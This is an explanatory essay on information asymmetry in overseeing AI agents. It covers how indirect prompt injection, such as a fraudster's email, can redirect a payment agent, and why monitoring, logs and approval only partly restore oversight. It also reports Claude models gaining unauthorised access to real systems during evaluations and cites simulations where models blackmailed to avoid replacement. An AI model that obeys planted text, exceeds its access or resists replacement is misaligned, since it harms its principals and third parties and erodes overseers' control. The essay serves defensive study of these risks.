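# Information asymmetry and the oversight of AI agents that act on external inputs

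## How an AI agent reads, acts and reports

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool can be almost any program, such as a search engine, a mailbox, a code interpreter or a bank's payment service. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers can reach such agents, lists web browsing, mail and payments among the common tools.

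Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent by four abilities: it takes in material from its environment, keeps track of its state over many turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools. Chu argues that filters on the input and output are enough for a plain chatbot, because it takes one input and returns one output. This overstates what filters can do, but Chu is right that the two systems differ in structure. A chatbot's user types the question and reads the answer, while an agent spends much of its run on material that its user has never opened, and then acts on it.

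An agent's overseer is whoever checks it, and the simplest form of oversight is watching what the agent does. The argument that watching alone cannot secure an agent starts with what text goes into the model during a run, what text comes out, and how much of either anyone looks at.

### The agent loop

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at a small firm tells an office assistant, an AI agent, to read the 40 messages that came in this week, open the pages they link to, and pay the invoices that are due. One of the messages contains text from a fraudster who wants a payment to go to a different account.

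*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) stresses that the language model inside the assistant can only produce text. It cannot open a message or move money itself. To open a message, it writes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format with the name of a tool and the details the tool needs. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request. The harness also holds the credentials, including the mailbox password and the authority to pay, which the model uses through tool calls.

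A run then goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the model's input. It consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from the organisation that built the assistant), a description of each available tool, and the bookkeeper's task.
2. The model responds with a tool call, for instance a request for the list of new messages.
3. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the input.
4. The model receives the whole input again, now longer, and responds with its next tool call. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.
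5. The model produces text without a tool call. The harness treats this text as the final answer, shows it to the bookkeeper and stops.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an account that differs only in detail for agents built on the company's Claude models. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) prints the complete loop of Ark, a minimal agent for teaching and research. The loop is only 18 lines of code, yet Ark solved 8 of the 10 programming tasks in Valente's test. The loop runs the tool, appends the result to the program's memory and repeats, without examining what the result contains. Commercial harnesses allow checks to be added, but someone has to write them and decide what they should look for. Anthropic's harness, for example, lets a developer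 run code before a tool call executes or after it returns.

All the text the model works from is in one sequence, the context window. The window has a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's output takes up part of it. The system prompt, tool descriptions, task, tool calls and results accumulate there in order, because the model is stateless (it retains nothing from one call to the next) and the harness has to resend the relevant history each time. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

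If the fraudster's text is in the 17th message, it remains in the model's input when the model opens the 18th message and each linked page. The text is still there, in the same sequence as the bookkeeper's own instruction, when the model writes the payment calls.

The agent's rules of conduct are often text in that sequence too. Valente noticed that the model in Ark sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read. The remedy was another sentence in the system prompt, telling the model to read a file before changing it. This instruction makes the model more likely to read the file first, but the loop doesn't enforce it.

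Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and may fill the context window. Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with something shorter, usually a summary. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the process. If the bookkeeper had written "nothing over £5,000 without asking me" at the start of a long run, that sentence could be missing from the window by the time the agent reached the payments.

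### The parties

The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. A deploying organisation builds a product on it by writing the system prompt, choosing the tools and supplying the credentials. Anthropic calls this organisation the "operator", while OpenAI calls it the "developer", which can be confused with the model developer. The user sets the task. In the invoice case, the user is the bookkeeper, and the deploying organisation might be a software company that sells the same assistant to hundreds of firms.

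An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, here the bookkeeper and ultimately the firm. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the word more widely to include Anthropic, operators and users, who are given different degrees of trust.

The overseer may be the bookkeeper, a colleague in accounts or another program. There may also be no overseer while the agent is running. Anthropic observes that operators often do not follow conversations as they happen, and that some run automated pipelines with no human user.

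Forty senders wrote the messages, and other people wrote the pages behind the links. External input is anything the agent takes in from sources its principal did not write, and nobody gave these writers any say over the assistant. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to set this down in writing. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an instruction inside an email or a search result as information about that email or search result, and to take its orders from its principals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the sources of instructions, with the company's own fixed rules at the top, then developers, then users. Tool outputs and quoted text are at the bottom, under the heading "No Authority", and the model should ignore instructions found there unless someone higher up has delegated authority to them.

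These are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude. Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows a stranger's text as though it were an instruction from someone entitled to give one. The invoice case also suggests why the rule is harder to apply than to write down. An invoice is a stranger's request for money, with an amount and an account number, and the bookkeeper has told the assistant to act on invoices.

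### The invoice run

Suppose 12 of the 40 messages link to a page and five invoices are due. Suppose also that the product shows its user only the final results, which is one of the options Anthropic describes to developers.

| Stage | What the assistant takes in | What it does | What the bookkeeper sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | System prompt, tool descriptions, the task | Nothing yet | The task as typed |
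| Inbox | A list of messages, then the text of all 40, including the fraudster's | 41 tool calls | Nothing |
| Links | The text of 12 web pages | 12 tool calls | Nothing |
| Payment | Five confirmations from the payment service | 5 tool calls, each of which moves money | Nothing |
| End | Nothing new | Writes the final answer | Two sentences |

The assistant's two-sentence report might read, "I have paid the five invoices due this week, £8,430 in total. Three more fall due next month." The assistant made 58 tool calls before writing this. If each message is 250 words long and each web page 1,500, it also read about 28,000 words from strangers, which would take a person roughly two hours.

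*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes the final answer as the last thing the model outputs. In the basic loop, the same model writes it from the same context window, which still contains the fraudster's text unless compaction has removed it. The harness does not compile the answer from the payment confirmations or compare it with them, so the answer is not a record of the work. Bolin notes that a coding agent's primary output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and that its closing message only signals the end of the turn. Similarly, the main output of the invoice run is the five bank transfers. The bookkeeper's two sentences would fit a run in which one transfer went to the fraudster as well as they would fit a clean run.

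The same narrowing can happen inside the assistant. Many harnesses let an agent hand part of a task to a subagent, a second run of the loop with a fresh window. In Anthropic's version, only the subagent's final response goes back to the main agent. If the office assistant gave the 12 web pages to a subagent, the main agent would decide on payments from a summary, without the pages in its own window. The bookkeeper would then get a summary of those decisions.

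### Observable, recorded, inspected

People who call an agent's work "visible" or "transparent" can mean that it is observable, recorded or inspected. An item in a run, such as a message, a tool call or a passage of the model's reasoning, is observable to a party if that party has the access needed to see it. The item is recorded if a stored copy exists, and inspected if an overseer has looked at it.

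Different parties can observe different items. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec*, users typically see only the messages meant for them and may not know that the deploying organisation's instructions exist. Some OpenAI models also reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI withholds that reasoning from both users and deploying organisations, though it may show them a summary. The company that trained the model may therefore be able to read reasoning that the firm whose money is at stake cannot.

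An item can be observable for a moment and leave no record. For example, the owners of the web pages in the invoice run can change them at any time. If the harness has not stored the text it fetched, a colleague who follows the link on Thursday may not find what the assistant read on Tuesday. The context window is not a reliable record either, because compaction discards parts of it. Anthropic lets developers archive the full transcript just before compaction, and its software normally writes a transcript to disk during a run, even when the product displays only the final result.

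The holder of a record may also be unable to read it. Codex carries some of the model's reasoning as an encrypted item that the user cannot read. The program on the user's machine sends this item back with each request, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it. Bolin explains that for customers who have opted for OpenAI's Zero Data Retention, the company keeps the decryption key but not the data.

The widest gap is between recording what agents do and inspecting the records. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed the stored transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well its models can break into computer systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during the tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Six of the 141,006 runs reviewed were involved,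 and the earliest incident dated from April, according to the software developer Willison (2026), who quotes the figures from Anthropic's post. These tests are very different from paying invoices, and Anthropic deserves some credit for looking and for publishing the result. But the evidence had been in storage for roughly three months before the review found it. Spot checks would probably have missed it, since someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening any of the six.

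Inspection also has to come in time. A deploying organisation can make the harness pause before each payment and ask a person to approve it, so that someone sees at least the request before the money moves. Without this pause, the five transfers may go through within seconds of each other. A bookkeeper who reads the transcript the next morning can find the changed account number and call the bank, but the bank may not recover the money.

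The 17th message was observable throughout. It was in the bookkeeper's inbox, the mail server had a copy, and the transcript probably had another. The bookkeeper did not open it because the assistant was meant to save them two hours of reading.

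## Information asymmetry: hidden information and hidden action

For decades, economists have studied situations like that of the bookkeeper who left the 17th message unopened, mostly with human beings in the assistant's place. Principal-agent theory deals with what can go wrong when a principal delegates a task to an agent, such as a mechanic, an estate agent or a chief executive. An information asymmetry exists when one party knows or sees something relevant that the other does not.

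LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives everyday examples. A customer who orders groceries online wants fresh ones, but the grocer wants to get rid of whatever is about to expire. A car owner wants only the necessary repairs, but the mechanic earns more from unnecessary ones. These conflicts of interest would do little harm if the customer could watch the grocer fill the bag, or if the car owner understood engines. LaCroix cites the economists Laffont and Martimort for the claim that if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes even an agent with opposed aims do exactly what the principal would have done.

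### Hidden information, hidden action and facts nobody can prove

Hidden information is something the agent knows about itself, such as how competent it is, that the principal does not know when choosing an agent. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the standard example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a defective one will not pay extra for a sound one. Owners of sound cars then stop selling, so the cars left on the market are worse on average.

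A firm that buys an AI agent is in a similar position to the car buyer. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that a buyer may struggle to tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised business task. One important fact hidden from the bookkeeper's firm is how often the assistant obeys text that a stranger has planted. The vendor may have tested this, but the firm probably has not.

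Hidden action comes after delegation. The principal cannot observe what the agent does, and the agent may take advantage of that, which economists call moral hazard. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a gold miner can work hard or idle, and the employer sees only the find, which is worth either $2,000 or $500. The chance of the larger find is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if he idles. With a fixed wage (zero here), the miner idles and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. If the employer instead pays $100 for a large find and nothing for a small one, the miner works hard and the expected profit rises to about $1,433. The bonus works even though the employer cannot see the effort, because the miner wants the money.

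LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, lists a further problem, non-verifiability. Both parties may know a fact but be unable to prove it to a third party, such as a court or a regulator. For example, the bookkeeper and the vendor might agree that the 17th message caused the wrong payment but be unable to prove it to the firm's insurer. A contract that depends on such a fact is hard to enforce.

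The fraudster's message is information that the assistant acquired while working, and it does not fit neatly under any of these headings. It arrived after the firm had chosen the assistant, and it is not something the assistant did. Rauba and colleagues treat such information as a main source of asymmetry between a subagent and the agent that supervises it.

### What a signal is worth

A principal who cannot see the action can look for evidence of it. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) showed when such evidence improves on a contract that pays according to the outcome alone, a result now known as the informativeness principle.

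Write *a* for the agent's action, *x* for the outcome and *y* for some further signal, such as a supervisor's note. The outcome depends on the action and on luck. The principal sees *x* and *y* but not *a*. Let *f*(*x*, *y* | *a*) be the probability (strictly, the probability density) of seeing *x* and *y* together when the agent takes action *a*, and let *f*ₐ be the rate at which that probability changes as *a* increases slightly. The signal *y* is worthless to the principal if and only if there is some function φ for which

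$$\frac{f_a(x,y\mid a)}{f(x,y\mid a)}=\varphi(x,a)$$

for almost all values of *x* and *y*.

The left-hand side measures how strongly an observation indicates more or less effort. The right-hand side does not contain *y*, so the equation holds when the signal adds no information about the action beyond what the outcome already provides. If it holds at every level of effort, then P(*y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*y* | *x*), so once the principal knows the outcome, the probability of the signal does not depend on what the agent did. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) describe the same condition by calling *x* a "sufficient statistic", and add that a signal can never have negative value because the principal is free to ignore it.

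In the gold mine example, a large find is twice as likely if the miner worked hard (a two in three chance, compared with one in three otherwise). Suppose the miner also hands in a timesheet, but fills it in the same way every week, whatever happened. A large find with a full timesheet is still twice as likely if the miner worked hard, so the timesheet adds no information about the miner's effort.

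Suppose instead that the employer can examine the drill bit, which is worn after 90% of hard weeks and 20% of idle ones, regardless of how much gold is found. A large find with a worn bit is nine times as likely under hard work as under idling, while a large find with an unworn bit is four times as likely under idling. An unworn bit therefore reverses the conclusion the employer would have drawn from the gold alone.

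A geological survey of the seam does not depend on the miner's effort, but it helps the principal judge that effort once the principal knows the outcome. A small find from a rich seam suggests idling more strongly than a small find from a poor one.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) shows that the principle can fail if the agent has options other than working slightly less hard. In its example, a researcher can work on a sensible project, shirk, or spend the company's money on a far-fetched project of personal interest. Hours spent in the office are evidence about shirking. But if the researcher is mainly tempted by the far-fetched project, those hours are worthless as a signal, since the researcher will be in the office either way. An audit of which project the money went to would help.

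A hijacked payment run is more like the far-fetched project than like shirking. The assistant opens all 40 messages and pays all five invoices, but it also sends an extra transfer to the fraudster. An overseer who checks only that the run finished and that the suppliers were paid would miss that transfer, just as counting office hours would miss the far-fetched project. Comparing every destination account with the firm's list of known suppliers would be closer to the audit.

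Holmstrom also found that any information about the action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. This result applies less well to AI agents because it depends on pay. An employer can respond to weak evidence by changing a bonus slightly, which changes the employee's incentive slightly. The bookkeeper can only let a transfer through or stop it, so weak evidence helps only if it sometimes changes that decision. The negative half of the principle still applies to AI agents. Evidence cannot help the overseer if, given everything else the overseer knows, it is equally likely whether or not someone has hijacked the agent. This condition applies to the assistant's closing report, the log and any alarm.

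### What changes when the agent is an AI agent

In Holmstrom's model, everything that affects the outcome apart from the agent's action is random. In the invoice run, however, a fraudster wrote part of the assistant's input and chose the words to change what the assistant would do.

The fraudster also has the decisive information. The mechanic knows that the repair is unnecessary, so a car owner might get the truth by asking. The assistant has the fraudster's text in its context window but may process it as an ordinary request, in which case only the fraudster knows that it is a trap. This weakens a traditional remedy, the duty to disclose, because an assistant that mistook the request for a genuine one would have nothing to disclose. Kolt explains that US agency law requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on material facts that it knows or should know, but considers it an open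 scientific question what an AI agent "knows" in this sense.

The assistant does not need a motive either. LaCroix argues that an AI agent has no inherent values, only objectives that people have given it, and that an information asymmetry can lead to failure even when those objectives match the principal's perfectly. Rauba and colleagues take a different view of AI agents' goals, citing experiments in which models in simulated companies resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. For them, a system is a principal-agent problem when it has both conflicting goals and asymmetric information. This disagreement does not matter for prompt injection, because the goal that conflicts with the firm's is the fraudster's, and the assistant can serve it while paying invoices as instructed.

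Kolt distinguishes disloyalty, which is often the problem with human agents, from incompetence at unfamiliar tasks, which is often the problem with AI agents. Obeying text planted by an attacker is closer to incompetence, except that the attacker is deliberately searching for weaknesses.

Economists' remedies mostly rely on the agent's motives. Rauba and colleagues describe a scheme for controlling agents as a decision rule, which settles what outcomes are possible, and a transfer rule, which attaches payments or penalties to them. The miner's bonus is a transfer rule. It has no obvious equivalent for the office assistant because robots "don't necessarily care about money", as the legal scholars Lemley and Casey put it in a line Kolt quotes. Fines, prison and a bad reputation don't deter the assistant either. A developer could try to build an agent that values its own funds or freedom, but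 Kolt warns that it might then compete with its principal for money or resist being switched off.

There are two partial exceptions. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, mention research in which the promise of a tip in the prompt improved a language model's performance. But such a promise is only text in the context window, and the fraudster can write one too. The other exception is training, when developers use rewards to shape a model's behaviour. Rauba and colleagues think this makes the assumption of self-interested choice a better fit for language models than for people. They may be right, but the developer sets those rewards before the sale, and the bookkeeper cannot adjust them. The deploying organisation can still set the decision rule, for instance by restricting which accounts the assistant can pay.

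### Liability for developers, deployers and users

Companies respond to money, so the incentives have to fall on those that build, deploy or use the agent. The law does this mainly through liability. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A firm that bought a finished assistant usually could have done little to prevent the harm. Gabison and Xian make a similar point using the economic idea of the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Users may be unable to assess an agent's defects or to fix any they find.

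Under US law, liability for harm caused by an agent depends largely on whether a court regards the agent as a product or a service. Gabison and Xian say that for software this remains a question of fact in each case. If the agent is a product, courts usually apply strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays for harm from a defect no matter how careful it was. If it is a service, they usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care.

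The organisation that uses the agent can be liable as well. Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the US common law, which makes a principal liable for harm caused by its negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Gabison and Xian apply two of these to AI agents:

- **Negligent selection** is choosing an agent without reasonable checks on how it works. A firm that gave an assistant access to its bank account without asking how it handles hostile messages might be an example.
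- **Negligent supervision** is failing to take reasonable care to monitor or control the agent once it is working. How much care is reasonable depends on the risk. Gabison and Xian expect more supervision of an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials than of one that books a holiday.

These rules were developed for human agents. Kolt uses them as a model for new rules but does not claim that agency law already applies to AI agents. Gabison and Xian doubt that a language model can consent to an agency relationship.

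The rules also protect third parties. If the fraudster's text led the assistant to email customers' bank details to a stranger, the customers could accuse the firm of negligent supervision. In the invoice run, the firm is the victim. It would have to seek compensation from the vendor, and its chances of getting it might depend on their contract. Gabison and Xian think providers and users should divide the risk by contract, but they note that providers are reluctant to accept a risk they can't estimate because they don't know how customers will use the product.

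A badly designed liability rule could make matters worse. Agency law tends to hold principals responsible for agents they control. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that operators of AI programs could then escape liability by failing to control them. The *Restatement*'s rule on negligence partly avoids this problem, because failing to control the agent is itself a ground for liability. But the rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Prompt injection is probably an easier case than most, because vendors know about it, and a company that deployed an email assistant in 2026 would struggle to argue that a malicious email was unforeseeable.

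Proof is a bigger obstacle. A customer who cannot show that planted text caused a payment may have no case, which is again the problem of non-verifiability. However, Gabison and Xian explain that if a system is too opaque for anyone to trace the fault, courts may infer carelessness from the harm itself. Liability pays out only after the loss. It can make a vendor more careful beforehand, but it does not identify which precautions work. If no amount of monitoring is enough, reasonable care would have to include controlling what the agent can do.

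### Fundamental, or an engineering gap?

The asymmetry may be temporary. Unlike human employees, AI agents can automatically produce detailed records of their activities, and Kolt acknowledges that they are in some respects easier to examine than people. A computer could in principle read every message, page and tool call in real time. Rauba and colleagues consider a version of this objection to their own position, that better technology will let one AI system fully observe all the others.

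They reply first that the asymmetry may well be fundamental. Language models store and process information as patterns of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably, and some researchers have proposed models that do more of their reasoning in this form and less in words. Even a principal with access to all these numbers might be unable to infer what the agent intends. They also reply that the asymmetry will persist even if it is not fundamental, because monitoring takes time and effort. If it took none, they argue, there would be little reason to delegate.

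The reply about internal processing is good if the worry is an agent with secret goals, but weaker if the worry is prompt injection. Access to the model's internals might help show whether the fraudster's instruction had taken effect, but finding the instruction doesn't require that access, because it is plain text in the bookkeeper's inbox.

The argument about effort applies more directly, since avoiding two hours of reading was the reason for using the assistant. But Rauba and colleagues overstate it. People delegate work because it takes effort, but checking it can take much less. Comparing five account numbers with a supplier list takes a few minutes. By Holmstrom's principle, the overseer needs only a signal whose probability differs between a clean run and a hijacked one, not everything the agent saw. It is an empirical question whether easily checked signals of this kind exist for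 most of what agents do, and whether they arrive before the damage. They are easy to find for payments to known suppliers, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for an agent that writes software or answers customers' letters.

Having a second AI system do the reading would remove much of the cost. But that system would also read the fraudster's text, and Kolt notes that monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor. Kolt's other reservation applies to monitoring by people as well as machines. Monitoring identifies problems, but something else has to prevent them. An alarm can prevent a loss by stopping a transfer only if somebody has arranged beforehand for the transfer to wait.

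### The argument against relying on watching

So the asymmetry between an overseer and an AI agent is at least partly a matter of engineering and cost, and better tools might close it. The case for thinking that they won't close it far enough has five premises:

1. AI agents cannot reliably tell a stranger's instruction from their principal's.
2. Overseers do not see what agents read.
3. An agent's own report may omit a hijack.
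4. Logs and monitors restore sight only in part.
5. Approval of single actions does not make up the difference.

Therefore, watching alone cannot secure an AI agent, and its powers must be limited in advance.

This claim needs testing and could be wrong. "Secure" means that an attacker who keeps trying will rarely succeed. It cannot mean that nothing ever goes wrong, since no firm expects that of its staff. The standard is still demanding, because if each planted message had a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. "Reliably" in premise 1 has to be read with this standard in mind.

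Good enough results on some of the premises would defeat the argument. If models ignored planted instructions almost every time, even when attackers adapted their wording, premise 1 would be false and the others would matter much less. If a monitor caught nearly every hijack before the money moved, without stopping so many legitimate payments that the firm turned it off, monitoring might be enough even if premises 1 to 3 held. Premise 2 is the hardest to dispute as a description of how people use agents today, but a firm with enough at stake could change that habit by paying someone to read.

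The five premises are also not enough to support the second half of the conclusion. Even if watching an agent fails, limiting what it can do might fail too, or might leave the agent not worth having. An assistant that can pay only known suppliers cannot send money to the fraudster's account, but it also cannot pay the first invoice from a new supplier.

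## Instructions and data: why an agent obeys text its user did not write

When the office assistant starts making payments, its context window contains instructions from both the bookkeeper and the fraudster. According to premise 1, AI agents cannot reliably tell the two apart. That premise was easy to defend in 2025 but is harder to defend now, because developers have trained their models to ignore strangers' instructions, and attacks on the best models succeed much less often in tests.

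### Prompt injection and its neighbours

"Prompt injection" refers to text that an agent obeys even though the writer has no authority over the agent. The term dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. Researchers call the version that affects agents "indirect" prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read. The usual reference is *Not what you've signed up for*, a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues.

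Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, assume the same kind of attacker as Greshake's paper. This person cannot change the system prompt or the user's request, but can send an email, post a product review or comment on a document. Choi and colleagues write the model's input as instructions *I* and data *D*. They divide the data into a trusted part *D*ₜ, such as the sender's address that the mail service fills in, and an untrusted part *D*ᵤ, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds some text, *D*ₐ, to the untrusted part. The injection succeeds if

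$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,\,(D_t,\;D_u\,\|\,D_a)\big)\;\approx\;\mathrm{LLM}\big(I\,\|\,D_a,\;(D_t,\;D_u)\big)$$

where ‖ joins two pieces of text. In words, the model produces almost the same output as if the attacker's text had been among its instructions. The fraudster's sentence then works about as well as if the bookkeeper had typed it.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in both attacker and victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attempt by the user to make a model do what its developer has forbidden, such as explain how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to turn the model against its user, for instance by having it leak files or send emails. The two can rely on similar tricks, but even a firm that trusts its bookkeeper not to attempt a jailbreak has good reason to worry about prompt injections in incoming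 email.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that has been around for nearly 30 years. A website is vulnerable to SQL injection if it builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the part of the command meant for data and start a new command, which the database then runs. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats that text as a command.

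### Authority and wording

The definition depends on the author's authority, and some cases show how awkward that is.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to install a program by following its README, the file of instructions that usually comes with software. The agent obeys the README even though a stranger wrote it. This is not prompt injection, because the developer has given the README some authority, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows. That authority covers installing the program, but not a line that tells the agent to upload the developer's passwords. It is less clear whether the authority covers a line that turns off a security check to make the installation easier, because the developer didn't say how far it extended and probably never thought about it.

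Some websites carry a notice that AI agents may not use them. The notice is an order to the agent from someone who is not its principal. Yet an agent that leaves the site and tells its user why is behaving well, because the site's owner has some authority over the site, though none over the agent. A human assistant would treat the notice like a "staff only" sign on a door. The same sentence would be an attack if a rival had posted it among a shop's customer reviews to drive agents away.

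Or suppose that a colleague emails the bookkeeper, "Can you send me the March figures by noon?" If the bookkeeper has told the assistant to deal with routine requests, replying is part of the job. If the bookkeeper asked only for a summary of the inbox, an assistant that sends the figures has obeyed someone who had no authority to instruct it. The email is identical in both cases, and it would be identical if a thief had sent it from the colleague's account.

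An agent therefore cannot tell from an instruction's wording alone whether to obey it. It has to know who wrote the instruction and what its principal has authorized that person to request. This is a serious problem for filters that look for suspicious wording. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks were not obviously harmful. In one, the attacker claimed that a new company policy required deleting a certain file whenever someone moved a meeting. An office manager could send the same message in earnest, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of legitimate email.

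### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the billing records were also stored. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was acting for two parties, with permissions from both, and could not determine which party's permission it was using.

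The office assistant is also a deputy, since it has the firm's authority to make payments. The fraudster lacks that authority and so tries to get the assistant to make the payment. According to David C, a successful injection could at worst let an attacker do whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it use each party's own permissions for that party's requests. Hardy's compiler would then write the user's output with the user's permissions, and the attempt to write to the billing file would fail. But this works only if the deputy can identify whose request it is carrying out. A language model generates each tool call from its whole context window, and nothing in the call shows whether it came from the bookkeeper's text or the fraudster's. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

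A database engine has separate operations for executing a command and storing a value, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can train it to give some of those tokens more weight as instructions, but the distinction between instructions and data is not built in. David C concludes from this that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that organisations should manage it as a permanent risk. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025.

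A parameterised query is safe against every possible input, and the argument is convincing that training cannot offer the same guarantee. It is much less informative about how often a trained model will obey text it should not. A human clerk also has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, since the clerk reads the manager's note and the stranger's letter in the same way. Clerks learn the difference anyway, and most of them do not send money just because a letter asks for it, though con artists fool some of them. Researchers have to measure how often a trained model makes the same mistake.

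### Training models to rank their sources

The harness puts labels around the system prompt, the user's message and each tool result to show where each came from, and developers train the model to follow instructions only from the first two. The labels are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, so the model can learn to follow this rule, but nothing guarantees that it will.

This training appears to work. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, but single attacks still succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 63%. Eight months later, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Schneier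 on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 figures from Anthropic's system card, a document describing the model's capabilities and risks.

TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and using graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attack patterns. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models were already close to a perfect score. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, so it helped to write the test on which its own model came first. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker, which it says it funds independently, with similar results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model, with an attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks,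 and that Anthropic's models were close behind. The tracker includes Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to invent attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly from the user but on 3.77% of those that arrived through a tool. For its successor, GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 97.13% robustness to indirect attacks, a failure rate of 2.87%. OpenAI also calls its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol". The comparison is modest because attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20% of the time in the benchmark that Opus 5 led.

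| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | | 20.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
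| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 3.77% | | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 2.87% | | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | | 2.3% in 15 | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | | 94.3% in 15 | iAfrica |

Rows from different tests are not comparable because the attacks and tasks differ. But the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 rows come from the same test, and the improvement between them is large. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's percentages are shares of attack attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

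Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in the last row, is an open Nvidia model that any company can download and build into a product. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists another open model on the tracker, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 64.7%. The bookkeeper's firm may not know which model its assistant runs on. Premise 1 is plainly true of some models that companies can deploy today, and the dispute is about the best ones.

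### Small rates and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 in the benchmark and against one model in a 2025 attack competition that dealt with concealment. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, and a fraudster can send 100 emails for almost nothing.

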